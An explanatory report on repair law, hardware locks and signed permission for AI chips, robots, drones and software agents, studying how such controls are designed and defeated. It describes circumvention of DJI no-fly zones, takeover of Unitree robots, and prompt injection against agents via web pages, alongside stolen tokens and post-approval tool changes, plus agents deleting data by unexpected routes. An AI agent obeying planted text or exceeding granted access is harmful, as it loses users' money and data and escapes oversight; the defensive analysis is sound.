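The exemptions to Section 1201 would be of little help to the owner of an AI chip who removed a licence check. Removing the check is not a repair, and the exemption for general devices covers products designed mainly for consumers. Section 1201 would probably favour the manufacturer, but this copyright law has not stopped console jailbreaks and is unlikely to deter a smuggler who is already breaking export law.

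### Repair laws in the states and in Europe

Like the Deere settlements, state repair laws require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals. Colorado's farm equipment law, in force since January 2024, was the first for tractors. Laws for consumer electronics took effect in New York in 2023, in California and Minnesota in 2024, in Oregon in 2025, and in Colorado, Washington and Texas in 2026.

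Oregon's law was the first to restrict parts pairing. It bars manufacturers from using pairing to disable an otherwise working replacement part, reduce the device's performance, or show misleading warnings about the part. Colorado and Washington adopted similar rules.

These laws have large gaps. Minnesota's exempts game consoles and farm equipment, and the farm equipment exemption helps explain why the state's attorney general had to use antitrust law against Deere.

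The European Union's repair directive has applied since 31 July 2026. Manufacturers of listed products, including washing machines, phones and tablets, must repair them for consumers at a reasonable price even after the guarantee expires. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons, which can include protecting intellectual property. The directive's effect will depend on how courts read that exception. The list also includes servers, but because the directive protects consumers, it does little for a company that runs a data centre. Farmers who buy tractors for their business must rely on an older EU regulation, which requires tractor makers to give independent repairers the same repair information as dealers.

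### Rules that ask for locks

Other laws push manufacturers to lock their products more tightly. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require most products that contain software to resist tampering. A manufacturer might cite this to justify refusing unapproved software, but the act requires protection against changes "not authorised by the user". An owner who chooses to install something has authorized it, so the text supports locking out owners less than the act's title might suggest.

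Vehicles have their own system, type approval, in which a regulator must approve a model before the manufacturer may sell it. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to meet United Nations cybersecurity rules, which require the manufacturer to manage the risk of attacks throughout the car's life. An independent workshop that connects its own equipment to a car can look much like an attacker.

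The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this conflict in 2023. FCA Italy, which makes Fiats, had put a security gateway in its cars. Independent workshops could still read fault codes, but to clear them or recalibrate a part they had to register with the company, connect through its server and pay for a subscription. FCA said cybersecurity required this. Two repair chains, Carglass and ATU, objected, and the court agreed with them that a manufacturer may not add its own conditions to repairers' access beyond those in the type approval regulation, even for a legitimate aim such as cybersecurity.

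### Trains that would not start

Farmers knew about Deere's lock, but a railway company in Poland says it did not know about the lock on its trains.

Koleje Dolnośląskie, which runs regional trains in Lower Silesia, bought electric trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag. In 2022 it sent them for major servicing to SPS, an independent workshop that had underbid Newag. SPS followed the manual, but the trains would not start. SPS then hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who spent months examining the software and got the trains running again.

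In December 2023, the researchers reported that the software would disable a train under certain conditions, such as after it had stood still for a certain number of days. They said some versions contained the map coordinates of competitors' workshops and would lock a train that had spent time there. They also said that one train would show a fault after a particular date.

Newag denies putting any such lock in its trains and has suggested that somebody else altered the software. It has also said that hacking trains endangers railway safety, and has sued both SPS and the researchers. Polish prosecutors and the competition authority opened investigations. The claim that Newag wrote the code remains an allegation until a court decides, though it is hard to see who else would have gained from a lock that stopped trains at the workshops of Newag's competitors.

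Newag's case against the researchers includes a copyright claim, and European law may protect them somewhat more than section 1201 would. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors. It is unclear whether a hidden lock counts as an error.

A hidden lock especially damages trust because it gives buyers a reason to suspect that any later fault is deliberate. They then find a denial like Nvidia's about kill switches harder to believe, even if it is true. Governments that want chips to stop working without authorization have a strong reason to disclose this before the sale and let buyers examine how the check works. Expiring licences make that examination possible because only the signing key has to stay secret.

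### Should safety functions stay locked?

Owners do misuse access, though repair advocates sometimes write as if every lock were about money. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. This exposed their neighbours to more pollution. An owner who disables a tractor's brakes or a robot's speed limit also puts other people at risk, so there is a good case for treating changes to these functions differently from repairs to a worn transmission.

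Deciding which functions these are is difficult. If the manufacturer decides, it has an incentive to describe its most profitable restrictions as safety measures. FCA cited cybersecurity to justify a gateway that also brought in subscriptions, and documents quoted in the FTC's complaint suggested that Deere saw its repair restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

A regulator may have better incentives, but it can be wrong too. In 2020 Massachusetts voters approved a law that gave independent mechanics access to cars' wireless data. In June 2023 the federal road safety agency told 22 car companies not to comply, because a hacker might use open remote access to interfere with steering or braking. Two months later it accepted a compromise that let mechanics connect from beside the car over a short-range link such as Bluetooth. The agency had at first objected to the whole law, although the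 danger came from remote access.

Legislators can also leave the tool open and prohibit certain uses of it. Colorado lets farmers have the repair software but forbids them to disable safety warnings permanently or put a machine permanently in breach of emissions law. The Deere settlement similarly allows emissions resets for repairs. This approach relies on punishing offenders afterwards, because the software may be unable to distinguish a reset after a genuine repair from one used to avoid a repair. That is reasonable for tractors, where one offender does limited harm. The case for a lock is stronger for a cluster of AI chips that could train a dangerous model, because punishment might come too late.

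That case would also have a stronger legal basis than Deere's did. The FTC settlement does not require Deere to break any other law, so a similar order would not force a manufacturer to remove a lock required by statute. A chip manufacturer that added a lock voluntarily would not have this protection, and customers could challenge the lock as Deere's did, especially if the manufacturer also used it to sell upgrades or keep out competing repairers.

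Even a lock required by statute should therefore restrict as little as possible beyond its intended purpose. If an AI chip's licence check also stopped a data centre from replacing a failed power supply or memory board, thousands of legitimate operators would want to bypass it, and some would pay skilled people to find a way. A smuggler could then use the same method.

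## Can signed permission govern robots, drones and vehicles?

When an AI chip loses its licence, it stops calculating, which usually causes nothing worse at first than an expensive delay. But a robot, drone or car may be moving or carrying someone when its licence runs out. It may also be in a tunnel or over a forest, with no connection to request a new one. Its owner can often access the motors and sensors directly, bypassing the computer that checks permission.

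### Stopping can be the dangerous part

A drone falls if it switches off its motors in mid-air, and a two-legged robot usually does too, because it stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). It presumably kneels because it is less likely to topple onto anyone from that position.

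Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has two kinds of software stop. One cuts power to the motors at once, and the other lets the robot settle on the ground first. The program that controls the stop has to keep sending messages, and if they stop arriving, Spot settles and then cuts the power.

Even a factory robot behind a fence can stop at a bad moment, for example while holding hot metal over a conveyor belt. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault, since a robot without permission may be working perfectly. Engineers should therefore decide in advance how the robot will leave each task if it loses permission, then test this by withdrawing permission at random moments. A few tests would not be enough. If a one-minute task includes three seconds in which stopping is dangerous, a single test has a 5 per cent chance of hitting them,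 and it takes about 60 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting them at least once.

### Three places for the check

| Place | What it can refuse | How an owner might avoid it | Effect of refusing during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Particular tasks, such as lifting a person | Fit a different computer | It can choose a safe way to finish |
| Motor controller | Speed or force above a limit, whatever the computer commands | Replace the controller on every motor | Joints freeze or go limp |
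| Battery system | All power | Fit a different battery | The whole machine goes dead, including its sensors |

Of these, only the main computer tracks what the robot is doing, but it is probably the easiest to replace. A humanoid may have 20 or 30 motors, so replacing all their controllers is more work. But to enforce permission, a controller must accept commands only from a computer it has been paired with. This is another case of parts pairing, so a mechanic who replaced a broken computer would need the manufacturer's approval.

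A sensible design would have the main computer check permission for tasks, the motor controllers enforce fixed limits on speed and force, and the battery block only startup or recharging. The fixed limits wouldn't need a licence, so they couldn't expire at a bad moment.

All three can work as designed and still act on a false sensor reading. For example, a rule about where a machine may go depends on an accurate reading of the machine's position. Drones have had such rules for more than a decade.

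### How DJI's no-fly zones worked

DJI, the Chinese company that leads the drone market, introduced geofencing in 2013 and tightened it after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. According to Fortune (2015), DJI's drones compared their GPS position with a map of restricted areas and would not enter them. Inside a zone, the motors would not start. A drone that reached the edge of a zone from outside hovered there, and the pilot could not fly it any further forward. Staying grounded or hovering is a reasonable safe state for a drone without permission.

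Pilots with a good reason could ask DJI to unlock a zone. They could unlock the less sensitive "authorization zones" instantly in the app if they had an internet connection. They could also apply in advance for an unlock that lasted three days by default, or up to a year by special request. The most restricted zones always needed an application.

DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample* (2024), a guide for developers, describes the licence that followed. DJI's server issued it for a limited period and for one flight controller, identified by serial number. The pilot downloaded the licence to the app, transferred it to the drone and activated it. It closely resembles the delivery robot's licence, although the guide does not explain how the drone recognised that a licence was genuine.

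Unlike a delivery robot, which can't work at all without a licence, a DJI drone without one could still fly anywhere outside the zones. If DJI's servers failed, pilots lost access only to some places.

### How owners got round them

By 2017 a small Russian business called Coptersafe was selling modifications for several DJI drone models. Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software* reports that some pilots paid hundreds of dollars for the modifications, which allowed flights even in zones that pilots could not unlock through DJI's own opt-out, such as directly above a runway. DJI strongly discouraged pilots from using them and warned that they could make a drone behave unpredictably.

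Coptersafe's spokesperson said the idea came from an aerial video company that DJI's zones had stopped from filming, even though local authorities had approved its flights. He also claimed that firefighters and police had asked for the product, according to DroneLife (2017). He had a commercial interest in saying so, but official guidance makes the claim about firefighters and police plausible. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* gives American emergency services a model letter to send to DJI, on letterhead, asking it to unlock their own drones.

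Modification became much more common in the war in Ukraine. In 2022 DJI offered to ground all its drones there by geofencing the whole country, according to Fortune (2022). That would have stopped Ukrainian volunteers as well as Russian soldiers from flying them. From 2023, Russian developers distributed altered firmware called "1001", which removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, according to an account published by Tufts University.

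The developers claimed that over 90,000 drones had been altered by August 2024, a figure that DroneXL (2024) reports experts doubted, and around 200,000 by March 2025. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that the firmware let drones use high-capacity batteries, so DJI's limit on batteries evidently depended on the same software as its limits on flight. The developers distributed the firmware only through special laptops connected to a central server, so when hackers disabled the system in July 2025, service centres could not alter any more drones.

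In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015), the security writer Bruce Schneier compared the zones to the digital locks on music and films and predicted that they would fail in the same ways. The first commenter on the post disagreed, because they thought the zones had a purpose other than stopping malicious pilots. Both were partly right, since anyone with a few hundred dollars and a motive could bypass the zones, but a careless tourist with a new drone would probably never have heard of Coptersafe.

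### Why DJI gave them up

On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. Updated drones now warn the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and fly on. DJI had started making the same change in Europe a year earlier (DJI, 2025), although compulsory zones reportedly remained around UK airports (The Verge, *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*).

DJI's best argument was that American pilots needed permission twice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, could approve many flights near airports instantly through an automated service. The pilot then had to apply to DJI and wait for its staff to review the request, even if a fire was spreading. DJI's zones also followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's map. The gate therefore checked DJI's map and DJI's approval instead of the FAA's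 permission, which was what mattered.

Drones that accepted the FAA's approvals directly would have resolved both complaints. But the FAA never required geofencing, and DJI had no duty to build such a system. DJI also had a reason to drop the zones, because doing so would save some staffing costs, according to The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* reports that he expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules. DJI replied that the authorities could now rely on Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate. But Remote ID helps find a pilot after an offence, and some of the smallest drones may not need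 it.

Five days before the change, one of those small drones damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the aircraft's path seems to have stayed outside the restricted airspace, so a geofence might not have stopped the drone. The incident is therefore weaker evidence for geofencing than it first appears.

The figures don't settle the argument either. Walker (2025), a witness from a drone company, told a House committee that the FAA had recorded 411 illegal incursions near airports in the first quarter of 2025, 25.6 per cent more than a year earlier, which implies about 327 in early 2024. DJI's change took effect early in the 2025 quarter, but drone sightings had already become a national worry in December, so the rise may partly reflect more reporting. Insurance Journal's *Increasing Drone Incidents Near Airports, Stadiums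 Prompt Alarm, Officials Say* (2025) reports that, a week after Walker's testimony, officials told senators of more than 3,000 drone events near airports since 2021. That is only about 170 per quarter, so the two totals probably count different things. DJI says Europe showed no evidence of greater risk, but it gives no figures.

I think the zones prevented some accidents, but nobody has shown how many. DJI ended them because running them cost money, annoyed customers and wasn't legally required, not because of hackers. A government that wants a gate to last has to give the manufacturer a reason to keep operating it. The United States has since moved the other way. In December 2025, its communications regulator put foreign-made drones on a list of equipment it will not authorize, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. It would be awkward to ask DJI to enforce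 American airspace rules while keeping its new products out of the country.

Without a gate, authorities mostly rely on punishment. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports charges against a man who said he wanted to film a church in Houston. Beijing went much further in September, when it extended its drone ban to possession within the city (ABC News, *Beijing bans drone possession in the city*, 2026).

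### When robots share a key

On 20 September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and the humanoid G1 and H1 robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots relied on shared built-in keys, and an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of one. In IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers warn that an infected robot could infect others nearby without anyone's help. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that actual spread would depend on how owners had set up and updated their robots.

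Police departments, universities and laboratories use these models. Unitree acknowledged the problem on 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, and said it had finished most of the fixes and would release updates soon, according to Particle News' *Researchers expose UniPwn flaws letting hackers seize Unitree robots and spread infections*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, the public record of one of the flaws, rates its severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

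If a remote off-switch had been protected by the same shared keys, the attacker could have used it too, on every robot with those keys. Researchers have paid relatively little attention to the security of such robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

Unitree also expects owners who want to write their own software to buy a more expensive educational version of its robots. This gives owners of the basic version the same motive as console hobbyists to look for a way to break in, and any method they find may also work on other people's robots.

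### What the rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closest to a general rule on stopping robots. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works at all times, halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and triggers protective movements where necessary. Losing a wireless connection must not create a hazard. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also let a supervisor stop them remotely or move them to a safe position. That supervisor can work for the operator, so the regulation doesn't give the manufacturer a veto over the machine's use.

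Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software from corruption, and the machine must record changes to it. Signed updates are an obvious way to protect the software, but the regulation does not require an expiring licence.

For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires car makers to protect software updates from tampering. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Rollback protection can prevent that return because it blocks versions older than a stored counter, so the car should raise the counter only after the new software has started properly. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, a car that needs its driver to take over normally allows at least ten seconds for a response before it begins slowing to a stop.

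China proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that they include cryptography, data recording and "whole-machine management", and that each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier. The ethics standard, which Unitree is helping to draft, would require a one-touch control for turning off the robot's emotional mode.

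In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown would also cut off any robot that takes its instructions from such a system over the internet, so the robot would need a safe way to stop. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off, and when.

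### The licence expires while a robot is carrying a patient

Suppose a hospital's lifting robots have the same seven-day licence as the delivery robot, renewed every day at noon. The manufacturer's servers have been down for a week, so the licence expires at noon on Monday, while a robot is carrying an 80-kilogram patient from a bed to a wheelchair.

| Response | What happens to the patient | What it gives up |
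|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | Stuck in the robot's arms, or dropped | The patient's safety |
| Safe-state routine | Reaches the nearest bed or chair | Strict enforcement for a few minutes |
| 24-hour grace period | Reaches the wheelchair as planned | Another day of control over every robot, including refused ones |

The immediate stop is the only response that follows the licence exactly, and it is plainly the worst. It would also often interrupt a lift. If the hospital has 20 robots and each makes 30 four-minute lifts a day, each is holding a patient one-twelfth of the time. With lifts spread evenly over the day, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one robot is holding a patient when all the licences expire. At noon, when wards are busy, the chance would be higher.

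A safe-state routine needs limits, or an owner could keep a robot working for days on the pretext of finishing its last task. A robot holding a patient might have ten minutes to put the patient down, with no new lifts allowed. If the manufacturer has refused renewal because the lifting software is faulty, the routine would depend on that same software, so staff would need a way to lower the arms by hand.

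The grace period turns a seven-day licence into an eight-day one, so a robot that the manufacturer wants to stop keeps working for seven to eight days instead of six to seven. The extra day gives the hospital time to call in more staff, but the robot may be carrying somebody else when the grace period ends at noon on Tuesday, so it still needs a safe way to finish.

Checking the licence before each lift would be better. If a lift takes four minutes and putting a patient down early takes two, the robot should start only when the licence has at least six minutes left. The licence would then expire with a patient in the air only if something had delayed the lift, and the safe-state routine could deal with that. The hospital would still need hoists and people to lift patients when the check blocked a robot, and some way to override the check in a fire.

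### Where a licence works and where only a button will do

Signed permission suits decisions that can wait until a machine is parked. Software updates are the clearest case, because a robot that rejects an unsigned update keeps running the old software. Another is high-risk optional functions, such as lifting people or flying near an airport. When permission for one of these lapses, the owner loses only that function, as with DJI's unlocks.

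Disabling stolen machines, such as the harvesters taken from Melitopol, is also a good use of signed permission, provided that the lock takes effect only when somebody next tries to start the machine. The owner then loses a day's work if the alarm is false, whereas a lock that took effect while a car was moving could cause a crash.

None of this helps a person whom a robot is about to hit. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers three metres in two seconds, about as long as someone might take to notice the danger and react. That person needs a button on the robot that works without a network, an account or a key. The button should cut or brake the motors directly, so that it still works if an intruder controls the main computer. Factories have long dealt with this problem. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins the history with a 1979 accident at a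 Ford plant in Michigan, in which a robot killed a worker.

Nobody can press a button on a drone in flight, so it needs an onboard routine for landing or returning home. DJI's drones already have such routines for lost connections and low batteries.

A stop button that anyone can press will attract some misuse. Children will stop delivery robots for fun and make some of the grocer's deliveries late, but a stop that always works is worth those delays. A driverless taxi should have its button inside, because a robber could press one on the outside to trap the passengers.

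## Can signed permission govern software agents?

A software agent has no motors to shut off and often no dedicated machine, so how far anyone can control it depends first on where its AI model runs.

Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers and receives requests over the internet. The developer can cut off an agent by closing the customer's account. This requires no lock on the customer's machine, so the customer has no chip to open or attestation key to extract. A banned customer may return under another name or switch to another company's model. But unlike console makers, the developer of a hosted model controls a computer that every request to the model must reach.

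The developer of an open-weight model gives up that advantage by publishing the model's weights as a file. Anyone can copy the file to their own hardware, and every AI chip now on sale will run it without requiring authorization. A signature can show that a copy is genuine, but the hardware's owner can use software that doesn't check the signature.

The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best hosted ones. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the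 model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. Moonshot had to make that decision before the release because it cannot withhold permission from a copy running on someone else's computer. Chip licences like the ones Petrie proposes could restrict those copies, but only on chips that require such licences.

Signature checks therefore do not limit what an open-weight agent can write or plan. But much of what people want from an agent, such as booking a flight or moving money, requires access to somebody else's computer, which can reject requests that lack permission.

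### How a person delegates to an agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people use short signed messages, called tokens, to give agents limited authority that services can check.

1. The person logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for who they are. The provider signs a token with their details.
2. The person registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets its own token with its identifier and a description.
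3. The person signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, the limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, such as an airline.
5. The service checks the signatures, the expiry time and the limits, then accepts or refuses the request.

The design extends OAuth, the standard for granting apps access to data such as your calendar. South and colleagues contrast it with putting a credit card number and a budget in the agent's instructions, where the budget holds only if the agent obeys. In their version, a booking service stores the card and enforces the limit itself.

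They recommend limiting which resources an agent can use, such as files, accounts and websites, rather than describing its task. An ordinary program can check an agent's requests against a list of files, but "draft a financial report" is open to interpretation. An AI model can turn a person's wishes into a formal rule, which the person then reviews. In one of their examples, the user wants an agent to have access to a project's folders, except the financial ones, and the model writes a rule that blocks "financials2023". The user would have to notice that this rule might not cover next year's folder.

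### The same pattern for tools and payments

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, works in much the same way. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, explains that a separate authorization server deals with the user and issues a short-lived token for one tool server. Under the current rules, the tool server must check that the token was meant for it and may not pass the token on to another service (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A token for a calendar should therefore not open an email account. However, *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) makes the whole system optional, and WorkOS confirms that it remains optional in the latest version.

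That version dates from July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the version's changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, some of them for tasks that continue long after the user has left. For example, an agent can use a "refresh token" to obtain new access tokens while the user is away. This is convenient, but the agent's permission then renews without anyone checking, as the delivery robot's does.

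Payment companies have designed similar schemes. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's permission is a signed mandate that includes a hash of the transaction. If a merchant changed the price, the hash would no longer match. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that lets merchants authenticate agents.

| Arrangement | Who gives permission | Who checks it |
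|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model's developer | The developer's servers |
| South and colleagues' delegation | The user | The service |
| MCP | An authorization server, usually acting for the service or the user's employer | The tool server |
| Google's payment mandate | The user | Whoever takes the payment |

The model's developer holds the key only in the first row, so the other rows are not really manufacturer-held authorization. A customer could replace a hosted model with Kimi K3.1 Pro and issue the same kind of mandate, and the bank would check it the same way, with no veto for the developer.

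### A check that the agent cannot reach

The main strength of these schemes is that they check permission where the money or data is held. A console owner has the device that does the checking at home and can spend years trying to break it. An agent without a mandate, or an owner who wants to forge one, would have to break into the bank or steal a signing key. South and colleagues point out that even a tricked or misaligned AI model can do only what the permissions on the resource allow.

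Signed permission protects only things that are accessed through somebody's server. An open-weight agent needs no signed permission to write a thousand fraudulent emails or to look for security holes in software its owner has downloaded.

Each server also checks only its own step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from company records. It reads the records, may send them to an outside service for processing, shares the draft with a reviewing agent and delivers the result. Each of these four steps needs its own permission, because permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to anyone. If the company checks only the first step, the agent can leak the records at any of the other three.

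### A mandate to spend $200 on travel

Suppose a woman wants to visit Lyon and signs a mandate that lets her agent spend up to $200 in total on travel before Friday. The bank keeps her card details, tracks the spending, and accepts the mandate only with a signature from her agent's own key. Each row of the table starts with the full $200 available.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
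| A $140 train ticket to Lyon | Allowed | It is travel and within the limit |
| A $240 flight to Lyon | Refused | It is over the limit |
| A $50 gift card from an electronics shop | Refused | The shop is not a travel business |
| A $50 gift card from an airline | Allowed | The bank sees only a payment to an airline |
| A $180 non-refundable room in Lille | Allowed | The mandate does not name a city |
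| A $200 room from a fraudulent travel site | Allowed, unless the bank recognises the fraud | The site has registered as a travel business |
| Two $150 rooms at the same moment | One refused, if the bank sets money aside before approving | Otherwise both checks find $200 available |

*Provable Authority* proposes a solution to the problem in the last row. Its system reserves the amount against the limit before issuing a single-use credential.

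The woman can lose no more than $200 through the mandate, however badly the agent reasons and whatever it reads. That is a much firmer guarantee than anyone can give about the agent's judgement. But the limit applies to each person separately. If a million people signed the same mandate and a fraudulent listing fooled 1 per cent of their agents, the fraudster could collect up to $2 million.

She could have closer control by signing a separate mandate for each exact transaction, which would give her a chance to see "Lille" before she signed. But she would have to read every request, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that agents which ask too often train their users to click "allow" by reflex. If she read one request in ten, a wrong request would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through.

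It therefore seems sensible to use a broad mandate for small sums and individual signatures for large ones. Some mistakes under the mandate are tolerable because the sums are small, and the user gets few enough signature requests to read them properly.

### The confused deputy

A fraudulent listing exploits what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting on their behalf. The woman's agent pays the fraudster with a genuine mandate, so the bank has no reason to doubt the signature.

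AI models are especially prone to this because they receive instructions and information in the same form. A hotel's web page and the user's request both reach the model as text, and text on the page can be worded as an instruction. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Ziling Zhou, 2026) cites test records from an Nvidia research assistant, in which attacks that planted false information or phishing links succeeded in every trial without defences. A well-defended agent should do better, but a bank cannot tell from a mandate how well defended an agent is.

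One remedy is to track where each piece of information came from. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the assistant may look up the recipient's address in a trusted directory, but a document it retrieves cannot authorize it to send the report to anyone new. The survey describes a system, ToolFence, that checks the source of sensitive values before a tool runs. The woman's bank could similarly pay only accounts on its own list of travel companies and ignore any account number the agent found on a web page. This would block a payment to a stranger's account, but not a bad deal from a company on the list.

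Somebody still has to decide which sources to trust, and a strict list blocks some things the user wants. If a small guesthouse in Lyon isn't on the bank's list, the agent can't book it.

### Borrowed passwords and stolen tokens

A carefully written mandate is useless if the agent can act without it. NIST says that giving agents the user's own passwords has "quickly become a common pattern". If the woman gives her agent her banking password, it can do anything she can, and the $200 limit no longer protects her. The bank may not know that an agent is using the account.

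Some companies make a similar mistake by running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account, which gives it all of that person's access. Agents with broad access can cause damage even when nobody attacks them. NIST warns that they may take unexpected routes to a goal and, for example, delete an entire dataset.

Thieves can also use an agent's credentials. Many services accept a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST notes that people often leave tokens and similar keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent or an intruder may find them. Tokens that expire quickly and work for only one service limit what a thief can do. A service can also require the agent to prove that it holds a matching private key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

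A stronger precaution is never to give the agent the credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credential and carries out only the exact operation that the user approved. The agent therefore can't leak the credential, but the custodian becomes an attractive target for attackers.

Most of these remedies are older than AI agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. But a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, so people in a hurry use one.

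### When an agent gains tools after approval

Even a well-protected credential may be out of date, because an agent can change after the credential is issued. Suppose a company approves an agent to write and test code, and the agent later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent can now send the code anywhere, but its credentials are still valid because they identify the agent and not its tools.

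Zhou's solution, published in March 2026, is to put a hash of the approved tool list in the agent's certificate. The list includes each tool's name, version, permissions and, where available, a hash of its code. Before each use of a protected resource, a verifier checks that

*H*(tools now) = *H*(tools approved)

and refuses access if the hashes differ. A person or organization then has to approve the new list. New messages from users do not change the hash, so the agent can carry on with ordinary work.

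Zhou built a prototype and tested it on a group of five agents that used real AI models to research and write reports. The prototype detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, an altered tool and a switch to a cheaper model. OAuth detected none. The prototype raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. It added about 10 milliseconds to a task of about 60 seconds.

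The seven-to-zero result is less impressive than it looks because Zhou chose the attacks to match the prototype's protections, and OAuth was never meant to detect a change of tools. The test still shows that the check adds little overhead and that existing credentials leave a real gap.

The hash also has gaps. If a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only the tool's public description, so the tool's maker could change the code without changing the hash. And if the list includes the ability to run any code, the hash records that ability but not the code the agent will run. The agent could then write itself much the same tool that the company had declined to approve.

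Frequent updates are another difficulty. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly would need 520 new approvals a year. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions in advance and renewing certificates automatically. This saves work, but nobody then checks each new version before the agent uses it.

To detect whether somebody has replaced the approved model, the prototype also reruns the approved model on the same input and compares the answers. This works better for some models than for others. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own earlier answers in 98.7 per cent of character positions on average. Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, matched in 16.9 per cent, not much more than the 11.4 per cent average for two different models. A regulator who relied on this comparison would probably falsely accuse many Kimi K2.5 users of replacing the model.

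Zhou assumes that the people and organizations who approve agents are honest. The method therefore suits a company that wants to control its own agents, and is less useful against an owner who wants to hide what an agent can do.

### Did the agent make the decision?

Whoever runs an agent can also replace its answers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases where developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. If the woman's travel agent runs on a start-up's server, the start-up could ignore the agent's choice and book whichever hotel pays the highest commission.

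Grigor and colleagues want each answer to come with proof that the declared agent produced it. An identity document lists the agent's configuration and the proof required for each part. When the agent calls a hosted model, an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection, so the start-up can later prove what the model's server replied without revealing secrets such as its access key. For public data such as share prices, a relay inside a trusted execution environment uses fewer resources and is often enough.

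In the researchers' tests, the notary method typically took less than three times as long as a direct request. At that rate, a four-second request would take up to about 12 seconds, which is tolerable when booking a hotel but annoying in a conversation. The researchers also built a trading agent that produced a proof for each of its periodic decisions.

The proofs do not stop the start-up from hiding answers it dislikes. Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the hotel that pays the highest commission. If the start-up runs the agent ten times, it has a 65 per cent chance of getting that choice at least once, and it can present that answer with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the host can suppress or select results, and leave the problem to future work. They also assume that the outside services, including the model's provider, behave as specified.

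### Agents that do not identify themselves

Mandates, tool lists and proofs work only if the agent presents them. An agent with the user's password can pose as the user, and an open-weight agent on a private computer has no provider that could report it.

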